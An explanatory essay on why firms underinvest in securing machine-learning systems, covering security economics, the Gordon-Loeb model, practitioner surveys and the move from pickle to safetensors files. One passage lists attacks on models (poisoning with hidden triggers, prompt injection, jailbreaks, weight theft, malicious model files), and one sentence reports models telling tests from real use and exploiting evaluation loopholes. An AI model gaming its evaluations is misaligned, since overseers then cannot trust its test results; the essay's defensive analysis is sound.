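# Incentives for securing machine-learning systems

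## Why those who could prevent a breach often do not

Machine-learning systems are computer programs that learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Banks use them to spot fraud, and hospitals use them to read scans. At least 700 million people a week use the leading general-purpose systems, according to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Attackers can fool these systems, steal them or tamper with the data they learn from. Engineers know defences of varying quality against many such attacks, but companies often leave them out. Researchers in security economics, a field that took shape shortly after 2000, explain such choices by looking at who pays for protection and who bears the loss when it fails.

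### British and American cash machines

When a customer disputed a withdrawal in the early decades of cash machines, the country's rules determined who bore the loss. In the United States, the bank had to refund the money unless it could prove that the customer was mistaken or lying. In Britain, Norway and the Netherlands, the burden of proof lay on the customer, who could almost never meet it. Ross Anderson wrote in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) that banks in these three countries became careless until epidemics of fraud ended their complacency, while American banks suffered much less fraud even though they spent less on security.

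It is odd that American banks did not spend more on preventing fraud, since they carried more of the loss. Anderson (2012) recalled in *Security Economics*, a memoir of the field's beginnings, that he had mentioned the discrepancy in a 1994 paper and was still puzzled by it when he had dinner with the economist Hal Varian in 2000. Varian thought it a classic case of moral hazard, in which people take less care because someone else will bear the loss. The law shielded British banks, so they grew lazy and fraud spread.

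Moral hazard explains the fraud more easily than it explains the spending, since a bank shielded from losses has little reason to spend anything. Part of the explanation must be that a large budget doesn't show that a bank is careful. A bank that refunds every theft wants to know how the thief did it, whereas one that can send the customer away has a reason not to find out. Anderson's textbook chapter *Economics* (2020) describes the same temptation among payment companies. Once a company has identified a new type of fraud, it can no longer tell the customer that she must be mistaken and has to bear the loss itself, so it is tempted to wait for others to discover the fraud. A bank that doesn't know how thefts happen can easily spend money on the wrong things. Still, the comparison only suggests a cause, because *Why Information Security is Hard* gives no spending figures and the four countries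 surely differed in more than their rules of proof.

Anderson concluded from the case that, in general, trouble is likely wherever the party that could protect a system is not the one that suffers when protection fails. This is commonly called misaligned incentives, meaning that the person or firm that could prevent a harm gains little by doing so, usually because others bear the loss. *Economics and Internet Security*, a survey of the field by Moore and Anderson (2011), gives medical records as another example. Hospital directors and insurers buy the record systems, and they care about accounts, costs and research. Patients care about privacy but do not choose the systems.

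### Harm to strangers, hidden quality and free riding

Moral hazard requires something, such as a law or an insurance policy, that protects people from the consequences of their decisions. Often people need no such protection because the harm falls on strangers from the start. This is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people who had no part in the decision. Varian cited the attacks of early 2000, when criminals took over other people's computers and used them to flood well-known websites with traffic. He observed that a computer owner might gladly pay $100 for software that protects her own machine, but would hardly pay $1 to stop attackers from using her machine against Amazon or Microsoft.

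Cybercrime can cost society far more than it earns the criminals. In 2010 one network of hijacked computers, Rustock, sent about a third of the world's spam. Anderson reports that it earned its operators about $3.5 million, while the world spent about $1 billion on fighting spam. If a third of that spending is attributed to Rustock, each dollar its operators earned cost everyone else roughly $100. The owners of the hijacked computers bore little of this cost. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) concluded more generally that externalities may lead private firms to invest less in security than would be best for society. It called this underinvestment rational, which means that even competent, well-informed firms may underinvest.

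Ignorance also does harm. Information asymmetry exists when the seller knows more than the buyer about how secure a product is, and here the term also covers products whose security neither side can judge. The economist George Akerlof analyzed this problem in the used-car market in 1970, and Anderson retells the argument with round numbers. A town has 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones, or "lemons", worth $1,000 each. Buyers cannot tell them apart, so they offer the average, $2,000. Owners of good cars won't sell at that price, and once buyers notice that only lemons are on offer, the price drops to $1,000. The good cars go unsold, although plenty of people would have paid $3,000 for one.

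When the market for antivirus software took off in the 1990s, buyers who could not judge quality chose the $10 product over the $20 one. Vendors in such a market gain more by spending on marketing than on engineering. The same problem affects firms that hold their clients' data but sell something other than security. *Cyber Risk and Security Investment* (2024), a Bank of Canada paper, models firms whose clients cannot observe their investment in security and finds that these firms invest too little.

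The value of independent certification depends partly on who pays the certifier. Under the Orange Book, an older American scheme, the government tested the products it meant to rely on. Under its international successor, the Common Criteria, the vendor pays a commercial laboratory and so has a motive to look for the least demanding one. Anderson had taken part in about half a dozen disputes over such certificates and found the scheme satisfactory in none of them, though disputed cases are a skewed sample.

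Free riding means relying on others' security spending instead of one's own. Criminals who empty bank accounts need people to pass the money on, and they recruit these "money mules" through websites. Banks get fake copies of their own sites removed within hours, but Moore and Anderson report that mule-recruitment sites stayed up for two weeks on average and that no bank or take-down contractor actively pursued them. All banks would gain if the recruitment sites were removed, but nobody can tell in advance which bank a given group of mules will hurt, so each bank leaves the work to the others. An externality also weakens the banks' motive, because they often reverse the fraudulent transfer and leave the mule with the loss.

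Varian showed formally that the damage from free riding depends on how individual efforts combine. Software testing depends on total effort, because every tester's hours add something. Other defences depend on the best single effort, such as the work of one gifted security architect, and most people will rely on that person rather than contribute. The worst arrangement is the weakest link, where one careless programmer can leave everyone exposed. Adding people makes a system safer when security depends on total effort and less safe when it depends on the weakest link.

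### How much protection a firm will buy

These ideas explain why a firm might spend too little, without giving any measure of "too little". The usual starting point for one is a formula by two professors at the University of Maryland, Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. They consider a firm with one set of information to protect. Without further protection an attack succeeds with probability v. The firm would lose L, a sum that already takes into account how likely an attack is. It can spend z dollars on security, which lowers the probability of a breach from v to S. The firm chooses the z that makes its total bill as small as possible:

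expected loss plus spending = S × L + z

Everything now depends on how fast S falls as z rises. Gordon and Loeb assume that each further dollar helps, but helps less than the dollar before, and that no finite sum makes a vulnerable system perfectly safe. One family of curves with these properties is

S = v / (αz + 1)^β

Here α and β, with β at least 1, measure how productive security spending is. The firm should go on spending until the last dollar saves exactly one dollar of expected loss. For this family that happens at

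z = [(vαβL)^(1/(β+1)) − 1] / α

If vαβL is 1 or less, even the first dollar saves too little and the firm rationally spends nothing.

Gordon and Loeb also tried a second family, S = v^(αz+1), in which very vulnerable systems are extremely expensive to protect. As vulnerability increases, the best level of spending rises and then falls back to zero. With α at 0.00001 and L at $400,000, protection is worth the money only when v is between about 0.1 and 0.7. Above that range, the information can leak in so many ways that spending an affordable sum barely helps. A firm can therefore have sound reasons to leave its most vulnerable system undefended, even when a breach would harm no one else.

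The best-known result is that, for both families, the firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of the loss it would expect without protection (v × L). In many cases the figure is well below that. In the first family with β = 1, the cap is 25%.

Gordon and Loeb proved the 37% limit for particular curves and left open whether it held for every curve that meets their assumptions. Jan Willemson's *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment* (2006) showed that it does not, so the limit is not the general law of security budgets that practitioners sometimes take it for. Willemson considered threats that a fixed sum b removes entirely, where the breach probability falls as v(1 − z/b)^k and stays at zero from b onwards. If k is just above 2, the best spending can approach 50% of the expected loss, and he showed how to reshape the far end of the curve so that it meets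 all of Gordon and Loeb's conditions. Without a minor smoothness requirement, k can approach 1 and the spending can approach 100%. With k near 1, each dollar removes about as much risk as the one before, so the firm has no reason to stop early and buys complete protection at any price below the expected loss.

Willemson added that there is no reason to think any real system follows one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, and the same is true of his own curves. Gordon and Loeb themselves state other limits to the ceiling. It assumes that the firm already has some security, so that further improvement carries no fixed cost. It excludes catastrophic losses, which a firm would pay extra to avoid risking, and it counts only the firm's own losses. In *Externalities and the Magnitude of Cyber Security Underinvestment by Private Sector Firms*, Gordon, Loeb and colleagues (2015) added outsiders' losses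 and found that the best level of spending for society exceeds the best level for the firm by at most 37% of the outsiders' expected loss.

### A worked example

Suppose a company has an automated assistant that answers customers' questions and can open their files. Attackers are certain to try to get at the files, and with no added protection they succeed with probability 0.4. A breach costs the company $2 million and its customers $6 million. The risk falls with spending along the first Gordon-Loeb curve, with β = 1 and α = 1/$50,000, so the first $50,000 halves it. The numbers are invented.

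| Spending on security | Breach probability | Company's expected loss plus spending | Everyone's expected loss plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 40% | $800,000 | $3,200,000 |
| $50,000 | 20% | $450,000 | $1,650,000 |
| $150,000 | 10% | $350,000 | $950,000 |
| $350,000 | 5% | $450,000 | $750,000 |
| $750,000 | 2.5% | $800,000 | $950,000 |

The company's own expected cost is lowest when it spends $150,000 on security, which leaves a 10% chance of a breach. The combined expected cost to the company and its customers is lowest at $350,000, where the chance is 5%. Spending the extra $200,000 would reduce the company's expected losses by only $100,000 (5% of $2 million), so it makes sense for the company to stop at $150,000. But the same spending would reduce combined expected losses by $400,000 (5% of $8 million), so the company's decision leaves the group as a whole $200,000 worse off.

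Both bounds hold by a wide margin here. The company spends about 19% of its own expected loss, and the $200,000 shortfall is about 8% of the customers' expected loss.

Suppose a law made the company pay for its customers' losses. If it had to cover all $6 million, it would choose to spend $350,000 on security. If it had to cover half, it would choose to spend about $266,000. Even that would close more than half of the gap between what it spends now and $350,000, because the first dollars spent on security reduce the risk most. Conversely, a company that could push all but $125,000 of an $8 million loss onto other people would spend nothing on security.

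A regulator could also require the company to spend the $350,000. In the Bank of Canada paper, a minimum level of security and a shift of losses from clients to firms both bring investment up to the efficient level. Lawyers draw a related distinction between strict liability, under which a company pays for the harm it causes however much care it took, and negligence, under which it pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. If a court set reasonable care at $350,000, the company would meet the standard, because doing so would leave it with a bill of $450,000 instead of at least $750,000. But the court would have to know the right figure, whereas under strict liability only the company has to know it.

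The formula also partly explains the cash machines. Suppose that carelessness makes security money half as productive, so that the company needs $100,000 instead of $50,000 to halve the risk. With its own loss still at $2 million, it now spends about $183,000 and faces a breach probability of about 14%. It spends more than its careful rival and suffers more breaches, which is the pattern that puzzled Anderson. But Gordon and Loeb take the productivity of spending as given, so explaining why a shielded bank would spend its security money badly in the first place requires moral hazard.

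### When a defence is worth its cost

Besides costing money, protection often makes the product worse. The company's assistant might refuse harmless requests, answer more slowly, or require customers to prove who they are, and some customers would leave. Suppose the company can raise its spending on protection from $150,000 to $350,000 only in a single step, which also costs it $150,000 in lost performance. The step then costs $350,000 in total and saves the company and everyone else a combined $400,000, so it is worth taking overall. If the lost performance costs $250,000 instead, the total rises to $450,000, and the step is not worth taking for the company or for society.

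From this follows a rule for when people protect their systems, called the adoption condition here. A defence is adopted when the loss it spares the adopter exceeds its cost to the adopter in money and lost performance:

fall in breach probability × adopter's own loss > money spent + performance lost

For society the test is the same, except that everyone's loss replaces the adopter's own. In the example, the left side is $100,000 for the company and $400,000 for everyone. The company will turn down any package of the same strength that costs between these two sums, even though society would want it. Better incentives can close this gap, but they do not make every defence worthwhile. At a total cost of $450,000, a company that bore all the harm would still decline, and would be right to. An undefended system is therefore not proof of bad incentives, because one also has to know what the defence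 would have cost, including its effect on the product.

Whether an internet security standard spreads can depend on whether it benefits its first adopters. DNSSEC, which protects the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses, helps little until many others have adopted it, so nobody wanted to go first. SSH, which encrypts remote logins, spread because it immediately benefited each firm that installed it on its own network. Moore and Anderson, who make this comparison, also cite a study by Cormac Herley, which concluded that computer users are rational to ignore security advice. If everyone read the address of every website they visited to catch fakes, the lost working time would be worth more than the money the fakes steal.

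The prospect of losing business can deter a company from adding security more than the time the work would take. In the 1990s Microsoft wanted to make Windows the standard system for personal computers, so it needed other companies to write programs for it. Strict access controls would have made those programs harder to write. Anderson argues that it was rational to ship an open system early and repair it later, at least until Windows had become the standard. On this reading, Microsoft left out strict controls mainly because they might have lost it the market, not because its engineers were careless, so a larger security budget alone would not have changed the result.

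A firm may also delay protection, whoever bears the loss, because it faces many possible attacks and does not know which of them criminals will find cheapest. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore modelled a defender in this position who can add protection round by round, and showed that it can be rational to protect little at first, wait for an attack and then fix whatever failed. Moore and Anderson consider such uncertainty as powerful an explanation of low spending as externalities. If that is right, making firms liable will sometimes change less than the worked example suggests, because a firm that bears the whole loss may still not know where to spend its money. However, waiting is cheap only when the first breach is small and the repair is quick.

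### What machine learning changes

Machine-learning systems are often slow to repair, for reasons that depend on how they are made. A developer collects examples, such as labelled photographs or a large part of the text on the internet, and runs a program that adjusts a great many numbers until the system's outputs fit the examples. This process is called training. It produces a model, and the numbers are called the model weights. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. A frontier lab is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind, that develops the most capable AI models. The deployer is the firm that builds a model into a product or uses it in its business, and it is often a different firm from the developer. An AI agent is a model that can take actions with tools, such as browsing, sending mail or running code.

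Attackers can aim at each stage of this process:

- In data poisoning, someone tampers with the training data so that the trained model misbehaves, perhaps only when a secret trigger appears.
- An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so that a model misjudges it, for instance a road sign with a few stickers that a car's camera system mistakes for a different sign.
- Prompt injection is text planted in what a model reads, such as a web page or an email, that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions.
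- In a jailbreak, the user words a request so that the model produces what its developer trained it to refuse.
- Thieves can copy the weights outright, or put a great many questions to a model and train an imitation on the answers.
- Carefully chosen questions can also draw out private records that were in the training data.
- A model file can carry hidden code that runs on the computer of whoever opens it.

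The last of these is an ordinary software flaw, as are many of the flaws that let thieves reach the weights. Engineers can correct the faulty lines and send every customer the same small update, called a patch, at almost no cost per copy. A flaw in what a model has learned usually can't be patched this way, because the behaviour arises from millions or billions of weights acting together, and people usually can't identify the few that cause a particular mistake. The developer can train the model further on corrected examples, or retrain it from the start, but then has to test it again, since changing one behaviour can disturb others. It can also put filters around the model, which catch known attacks better than new ones. A deployer that rents its model from a developer may only be able to add filters.

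Protection can also reduce accuracy. The standard defense against adversarial examples is to include altered inputs in training, which makes a model harder to fool but often somewhat less accurate on ordinary inputs. A filter strict enough to stop most injected instructions will also stop some legitimate ones. These errors add to lost performance, the last term in the adoption condition, every day, even if no one ever attacks the system.

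Buyers find it even harder to judge the security of a model than that of antivirus software, because the developer may not know how secure the model is either. Bengio and colleagues report that reliable safety testing before release has become harder, as models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the evaluations. Their concern is mainly that dangerous capabilities will go unnoticed, but a test that a model can recognise is also poor evidence of how it will behave under attack.

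Lastly, retraining is a fixed cost of the kind that Gordon and Loeb assumed away. Suppose the company with the assistant has to pay for a round of retraining before any of its other security spending has an effect. Protection lowers its own bill from $800,000 to $350,000, so it will pay at most $450,000 for the retraining. For everyone together, protection lowers the bill from $3.2 million to $750,000, so retraining would be worth up to $2.45 million. If retraining costs, say, $1 million, the company adds no protection and the breach probability stays at 40%. The company's narrow view of the loss therefore does more harm here than with ordinary software, where it left a breach probability of 10% instead of the optimal 5%.

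## Machine-learning teams that leave their models undefended

The company with the assistant chose its level of protection by comparing two sums. Professional machine-learning teams seldom make this comparison, judging by what they have told researchers since 2020. Many did not know that outsiders could attack a model, and others assumed that someone else would deal with it. Some researchers argue that teams lose little by leaving their models undefended, because many defences cost more than the attacks they would prevent.

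### Four studies of practitioners

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Kumar et al., 2020) reported on interviews with 28 organisations, most of which lacked the tools to protect their models, notice an attack or respond to one. According to *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2023), the organisations worried most about data poisoning, but only six were ready to assign staff to making models harder to fool.

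Two years later, *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022) drew on an anonymous survey of 139 practitioners from at least 26 countries. Some reported real attacks with adversarial examples and poisoned data, but respondents worried more about ordinary security problems such as weak access controls. Organisations had more defences if they had met such threats or expected to become a target. The adoption condition predicts this, because both raise the loss a firm expects from staying undefended. Practitioners who dismissed an attack as irrelevant often said that the way their firm used the model made the attack infeasible.

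This sample probably leans towards people who take the subject seriously. Grosse and colleagues recruited partly in online communities, including one for a toolbox for testing models against attacks. Nine people they approached declined because they knew too little about the subject or saw no relevance to their work.

Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023), in *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers to find out why defences were missing. The interviews averaged 80 minutes, and the participants were hired through Upwork, a freelancing website. The job offer did not mention security, so it gave people interested in the subject no special reason to apply. Nearly half had never heard of adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on models and defences against them. Only one had built a defence, only one had tested models for such weaknesses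 before release, and none watched for attacks afterwards. The study is better at showing which obstacles exist than how common they are, because the interviewees were all aged 23 to 37 and freelancers may see less of a company's security staff than long-serving employees do.

A more recent paper, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), reports that 68% of professionals expected security practices to affect a model's accuracy, but the researchers asked only twelve people. No number of people out of twelve rounds to 68% (eight would be 67%), and the question asked about "impact", which could be good or bad. Even if the twelve had been a random sample, eight such answers would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 35% to 90%. But the researchers recruited them at a 2023 conference for women in cybersecurity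 and among their university's alumni. Kakkad and colleagues acknowledge that the sample is too small to represent the industry. Their finding that people with a security background worry more about attacks is weaker still, because it is based on a question about whether machine learning is essential today.

### Who pays inside the company

Adding a defence takes an engineer's time away from a project with a deadline, and it may lower the model's score on the tests by which a manager or client judges it. If the defence later stops an attack, probably nobody will notice. One of the people whom Mink and colleagues interviewed said that projects left "no time nor energy to develop security defenses". Another said that banks would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose them money, and that the security staff should adapt instead of the modellers. Unless the firm pays a bonus for secure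 code, an engineer gains little by preventing harm. Incentives can therefore be misaligned within a single company, even when the company would bear the entire loss from an attack.

Security staff are responsible for defending against attacks but do not control the model. A data-science manager at a bank trusted its security team to be the first line of defence, although the two teams had never worked on a project together. The bank's clients could query its models, and a dishonest client might extract private data that way. Ordinary network security would not stop queries from authorised users. Other interviewees thought that web developers, the IT department or the company's owner should be held responsible for a breach. This resembles free riding, except that often nobody was doing the work that everyone relied on.

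Dividing the work between teams does more harm when the attack is poisoning. An attacker tampers with data that one team collects, but the damage appears in a product that another team runs, and a third may have to find the bad examples and retrain the model. Several of the interviewees did not know how their colleagues gathered data or whether anyone checked it. Raff and colleagues, relying on a 2019 estimate, put the cost of training an ordinary model at between $40 and $100,000. If retraining costs close to $40, a firm can sensibly wait for an attack and retrain afterwards, provided that it has kept a clean copy of the data. Checking incoming data looks much cheaper than retraining at the high end, but the team that would have to do the checking saves nothing from its own budget.

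Teams also have trouble finding tools. None of the 21 interviewees knew of a ready-made defence. Many said they would look for one in the programming libraries or cloud services they already used, and some had tried research papers but found them hard to turn into working software. Researchers have also studied attacks more than defences. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 88 papers from leading security conferences and found that 72% dealt mainly with attacks. A defence built into a popular library would spare thousands of teams the work of building their own, but its maker would receive only a small part of the savings.

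One interviewee, who worked on military intelligence, estimated that adequate protection would take three or four very expensive specialists and millions of dollars a year. Those who want such a budget have few incidents to justify it. When Apruzzese and colleagues searched a database of more than 1,600 reports of AI failures in August 2022, they found two results for "evasion", the usual name for attacks with adversarial examples, and six for "adversarial machine learning". Such attacks may really be rare. But a company that doesn't monitor its models won't have much to report, and its managers can then take the lack of reports as a reason not to pay for monitoring.

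Ignorance may explain part of this, since several interviewees wanted to learn more once they understood the attacks. But their field produces more than anyone can read, so they said they studied what their projects, clients or degrees required, and attacks on models almost never came up. One had taken security and privacy courses because large clients wanted to see the certificates, which is slight evidence that customers can change what engineers learn. However, Mink and colleagues knew of no certificate in defending models that those clients could have requested. The researchers recommend placing people who champion security inside machine-learning teams, but the interviews cannot show whether that would work without a change in what managers reward.

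### What a robust model costs

A model is robust if an attacker cannot reliably fool it with altered inputs. The main way to make a model robust is adversarial training. In ordinary training, a program computes gradients to work out how to change each weight slightly so that the model's error on an example shrinks. An attacker who has the model can use gradients instead to work out how to change each pixel of a picture slightly so that the error grows. Repeating this several times can produce an adversarial example that looks unchanged to a person.

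Adversarial training turns this attack into a lesson. For each training example the program first searches for the most harmful small alteration, and then adjusts the weights so that the model gives the right answer anyway. In symbols, it looks for the weights that minimise the average of

max over δ of error(x + δ, y), with δ no larger than ε

where x is the input, y the right answer, δ the alteration and ε the largest alteration the developer wants to withstand. In the Lamarr Institute's *Defense game*, a short introduction to the subject, the intuition is that training smooths the landscape of errors, so that no steep rise lies close to a normal input. Some versions mix altered and normal examples.

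Each step of the search takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so a ten-step search multiplies the computation needed for training by about eleven. Raff and colleagues put the increase at 100 to more than 1,000 times, which must include more than the search, perhaps larger models and longer training. A firm that retrains every quarter needs the extra computation each time.

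Robust models are usually less accurate because they have to give up some of the faint patterns that help ordinary models guess correctly but that a small alteration to the input can reverse. Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues wrote in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?* (2021) that every countermeasure proposed up to then reduced accuracy on harmless inputs. The benefit was also uncertain, because attackers who knew about a defence had repeatedly found ways around it. Researchers therefore turned to methods with a mathematical guarantee, but these tend to reduce accuracy more or require a larger model.

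How much accuracy is it worth giving up? Raff and colleagues offer a simple way to work this out. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, p the share of all inputs that are attacks, and z the accuracy that the robust model loses. Assume that every attack fools the ordinary model, and that the robust model handles attacks as well as it handles anything else. If a mistake costs the same whether or not an attacker caused it, and training is free, the robust model is worth having only when

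z < p × A

With an accuracy of 95% and one attack in every hundred inputs, the firm should give up no more than 0.95 percentage points. The assumption of equal costs matters a great deal, as the paper acknowledges. A borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, whereas a fraudster will have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack costs k times as much as an ordinary mistake, the same reasoning gives

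z < k × p × A / (1 − p + k × p)

For a model that is 95% accurate, the largest sacrifice worth making, in percentage points, is then:

| Share of inputs that are attacks | Attack costs the same as a mistake | Attack costs 10 times as much | Attack costs 100 times as much |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.0095 | 0.095 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.095 | 0.94 | 8.6 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.95 | 8.7 | 48 |

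The firm must also pay for robust training. Suppose this adds $100,000 and the model makes ten million predictions before the firm replaces it, so the extra cost is one cent per prediction. Suppose also that the robust version loses half a percentage point of accuracy. If one input in a hundred is an attack, and a mistake costs the same on attacked and ordinary inputs, robust training pays off only when a mistake costs more than about $2.20. Mistakes in many credit decisions would cost more than that, but a bad film recommendation would not.

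These limits favor robust models, since in reality some attacks fail against ordinary models and some succeed against robust ones. On the other hand, the calculation treats the share of attacks as fixed, although attackers may target easily fooled models more often. Samsinger and colleagues used game theory to model both sides' choices, and concluded that the maximum share of attacks might still be the most important factor in practice. In a follow-up, *On the Economics of Adversarial Machine Learning*, Merkle, Samsinger and colleagues (2024) supplied their model with 300 measurements of accuracy, robustness and computation required. They found that attacks that require little computation, which others had dismissed, were worthwhile for attackers. One example is a single alteration that works on many inputs. The defender did best by revealing as little as possible about the system.

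Discouraging every attacker may also cost more than it is worth. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models a defender who moves first and an attacker who responds. The defender may prefer to tolerate some attacks even when enough spending would end them.

### The case for leaving models undefended

Apruzzese and colleagues, some of whom worked at Meta and at the security company Norton, argue that attackers also weigh the money and effort an attack takes, and rarely use gradients. They examined a commercial system that recognises phishing pages, fake websites that steal passwords. In July 2022 it checked hundreds of thousands of pages and passed 9,174 doubtful ones to human analysts. Two of the researchers went through about half of these to find 100 that might have been adversarial examples. The criminals had blurred or cropped logos, misspelled words or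 left out the company's name, none of which requires knowing how the model works.

However, the researchers saw only pages about which the system was uncertain, so they would have missed any adversarial example good enough to make it confident that a page was harmless. They also admit that nobody can tell for sure from a picture how it was made. Still, the pages show that simple tricks often confused the detector, which leaves criminals with little reason to use anything better.

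Large systems also surround their models with other controls. Facebook's spam defence looks first for automated behaviour, then for fake or stolen accounts, then for unusual activity, and only then uses a model to judge the content. A spammer whose post disappears usually can't tell which layer caught it. Detectors without such layers did badly in a 2021 contest, where four teams disguised all ten of the phishing pages they were given from all seven detectors. One of these teams was a single person who needed 12 days. The contest allowed unlimited attempts and returned an exact score for each, neither of which a company has to offer.

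Raff and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from eight cases that others had described as real-world attacks. In China, criminals used stolen photographs and manipulated video to get past a tax office's face recognition, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. A robust model might have helped, but so would fingerprints or in-person registration. They also list digital signatures that expose tampering with training data, and having people check the model's answers at random. These random checks are useful whatever a firm decides, because they give it an estimate of p. They recommend robust training mainly where attackers can access the model itself, for instance because thieves have stolen it or it runs on customers' computers. Researchers who reverse-engineered an antivirus program that ran on customers' computers found words that made its model classify malicious files as safe.

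The argument depends on what attacks cost in the early 2020s. An executive at the security firm Sophos explained that the mathematics was cheap, and that the main expense was building a tool that could produce many varied attacks without leaving recognisable traces. If AI systems make that engineering cheaper, the attacks become more attractive, and a firm that skipped robust training for good reasons in 2022 has to reconsider. Raff and colleagues themselves expect that, as firms close the easier routes, attacking the model will eventually become the easiest remaining option.

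### When outsiders bear the loss

The case for skipping robust training is strong when the firm itself bears the losses from attacks, and weaker when outsiders do. Suppose that one input in a thousand is an attack and that a defence lowers accuracy by half a percentage point. If an attack costs the firm no more than an ordinary mistake does, the firm gains from the defence only if it lowers accuracy by less than 0.095 points, so it declines. If each attack also costs outsiders nine times what it costs the firm, and ordinary mistakes cost them nothing, the limit for the firm and outsiders together is 0.94 points, and the defence is worth having.

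But outsiders often suffer from ordinary mistakes too. When a model misreads a scan, the hospital's patients bear the harm whether or not anyone tampered with it. If they bear nine-tenths of the loss in both cases, the limit stays at 0.095 points for the hospital and for society alike. A robust model that misreads more scans every day could then hurt more patients than the attacks would, particularly since someone who wanted to falsify a diagnosis could more easily change the written record. The externality still matters for the training bill, because the hospital would pay all of it but bear only a tenth of the loss from mistakes. It might therefore refuse to pay for a robust model that would benefit patients overall.

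Doing nothing is hardest to justify when attackers extract private records from a model. Raff and colleagues class this problem as solvable because differential privacy adds enough randomness to hide whether any one person's data went into a result. Google, Microsoft and the US Census Bureau have all used it. But it makes results somewhat less accurate, which affects the firm immediately, while the people in the records suffer most of the harm from a leak. The banking manager's team faced this choice and was not concerned, because it believed general security measures were enough.

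The paper lists banks, governments and companies whose models go into other firms' products among the organisations that need robust models. Banks have a reason to secure their models without being told to, at least where the law makes them refund stolen money. A model supplier has less reason to, because its customers bear much of the damage from a weakness, which can hurt all of them at once. Customers could pay more for a robust model, but they would first need a way to tell it from an ordinary one.

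## The move from pickle to safetensors model files

Customers can hardly tell a robust model from an ordinary one, but a file's extension usually shows whether opening the model could run hidden code. Formats that could run hidden code dominated model sharing in 2022. Many developers have since switched to safetensors, a safe format, although they personally had little to lose by staying with the old ones.

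### A model file that can run code

Training a model from scratch is expensive, so engineers often start from one that someone else trained. The largest source is the Hub, a website where the company Hugging Face hosted more than 1.8 million models in July 2025. Each model sits in a repository, a public folder that its uploader controls.

Saving a model to a file requires converting objects in memory into a string of bytes. Python, the main programming language for machine learning, includes a module called pickle that can do this for almost any object. Pickle writes a list of instructions for rebuilding the object, which the computer carries out when it loads the file. *PICKLEBALL* (Kellas, Li and colleagues, 2025) explains that some instructions fetch a function by name from Python or an installed library, and others call that function with values from the file. A legitimate model file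 uses them to recreate the model's tables of weights. But an attacker can write a file that fetches a function for giving commands to the operating system, and those commands run while the model is loading.

Security researchers have warned about this danger since 2011. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (Casey, Damian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model file that deletes everything on the computer that loads it. Real malicious files on the Hub have stolen passwords or given an outsider control of the machine. Kellas and colleagues cite a study in which the rate of such uploads rose fivefold in a year. The danger also exists inside companies. In *BC-Breaking Change*, the PyTorch developer mikaylagawarecki pointed to an intern at ByteDance who attacked the company's training runs, partly by hiding code in saved models. The developer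 used the incident to explain why PyTorch, the most widely used library for building models, was about to change how it opens files.

Hugging Face released safetensors in September 2022. A safetensors file starts with a short header that lists the names of the weight tables and the type of number in each, and the rest of the file is the numbers. It contains no instructions, so a program that opens it only has to copy numbers into memory. The format is less flexible than pickle because the file can't describe how the weights fit together (the model's architecture), so the user needs a library that already contains this description. The format also doesn't protect against data poisoning, since a poisoned model's weights are also just numbers.

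### Who chooses the format and who bears the risk

The uploader chooses the file format, but any code in a pickle file runs on the downloader's computer. An honest uploader knows her file is harmless and gains little from choosing a format that would assure strangers of this. If an attacker later replaces the file with a malicious one, most of the victims will be people she has never met.

This externality makes the adoption condition hard to meet. A safe format spares the uploader almost no loss, so even an hour of work outweighs the benefit to her. She has a reason to switch only if switching takes no work or the new format is better in some other way.

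Downloaders could have refused pickle files only by doing without the models. Many also didn't know about the danger, which EleutherAI's *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* describes as well known to security specialists but not to most people in machine learning. Hugging Face had a stronger motive than either group, because malware on the Hub could presumably drive users away from its whole business. Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) says the risk had been acceptable while the field was small, but would become unacceptable once sharing models was central to it.

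### Faster loading and an audit

Safetensors files also loaded faster than pickle files. EleutherAI, a research group that promoted the format, reported that they loaded about a hundred times faster on an ordinary processor, though this doesn't affect how fast the model then runs. A program can also read only the part of the file it needs, which helps when a large model is spread over several machines. Users can time how long a file takes to load, but they can't see whether it is safe. Unlike the good cars in Akerlof's market, safetensors could therefore compete on a quality that people could observe. When one developer on the Hub asked what the format was for, another replied that the precaution mattered less than the loading time.

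Hugging Face, EleutherAI and Stability AI hired the security firm Trail of Bits to examine the safetensors software. In their May 2023 report, the auditors identified no critical flaw that would let a file run code, but they found some imprecise specifications and missing checks, which the developers corrected. The three organisations chose their own auditor, as vendors do under the Common Criteria, but they published the full report, so outsiders could judge the work.

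### How the defaults changed

Hugging Face also maintains transformers, a popular library for loading and running models, and its developers changed the library in stages. At first, transformers loaded the safetensors copy of a model if the user had installed the necessary software. After the audit, the developers planned to install that software for everyone, then make safetensors the default for saving some months later, when enough people could open the new files. This order avoided the problem that held back DNSSEC, where early adopters gained little, because most of an uploader's audience could already read safetensors files by the time her program started writing them. In January 2026, version 5, which *pypi transformers 5.0.0* describes as the first major release in five years, removed the option of saving in the unsafe format.

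New defaults don't convert old models, so Hugging Face also built a conversion tool, which people began using in November 2022. It makes a safetensors copy of a model and sends the uploader a request to add it to the repository. Anyone can run the tool on any public repository, so the uploader only has to accept the request.

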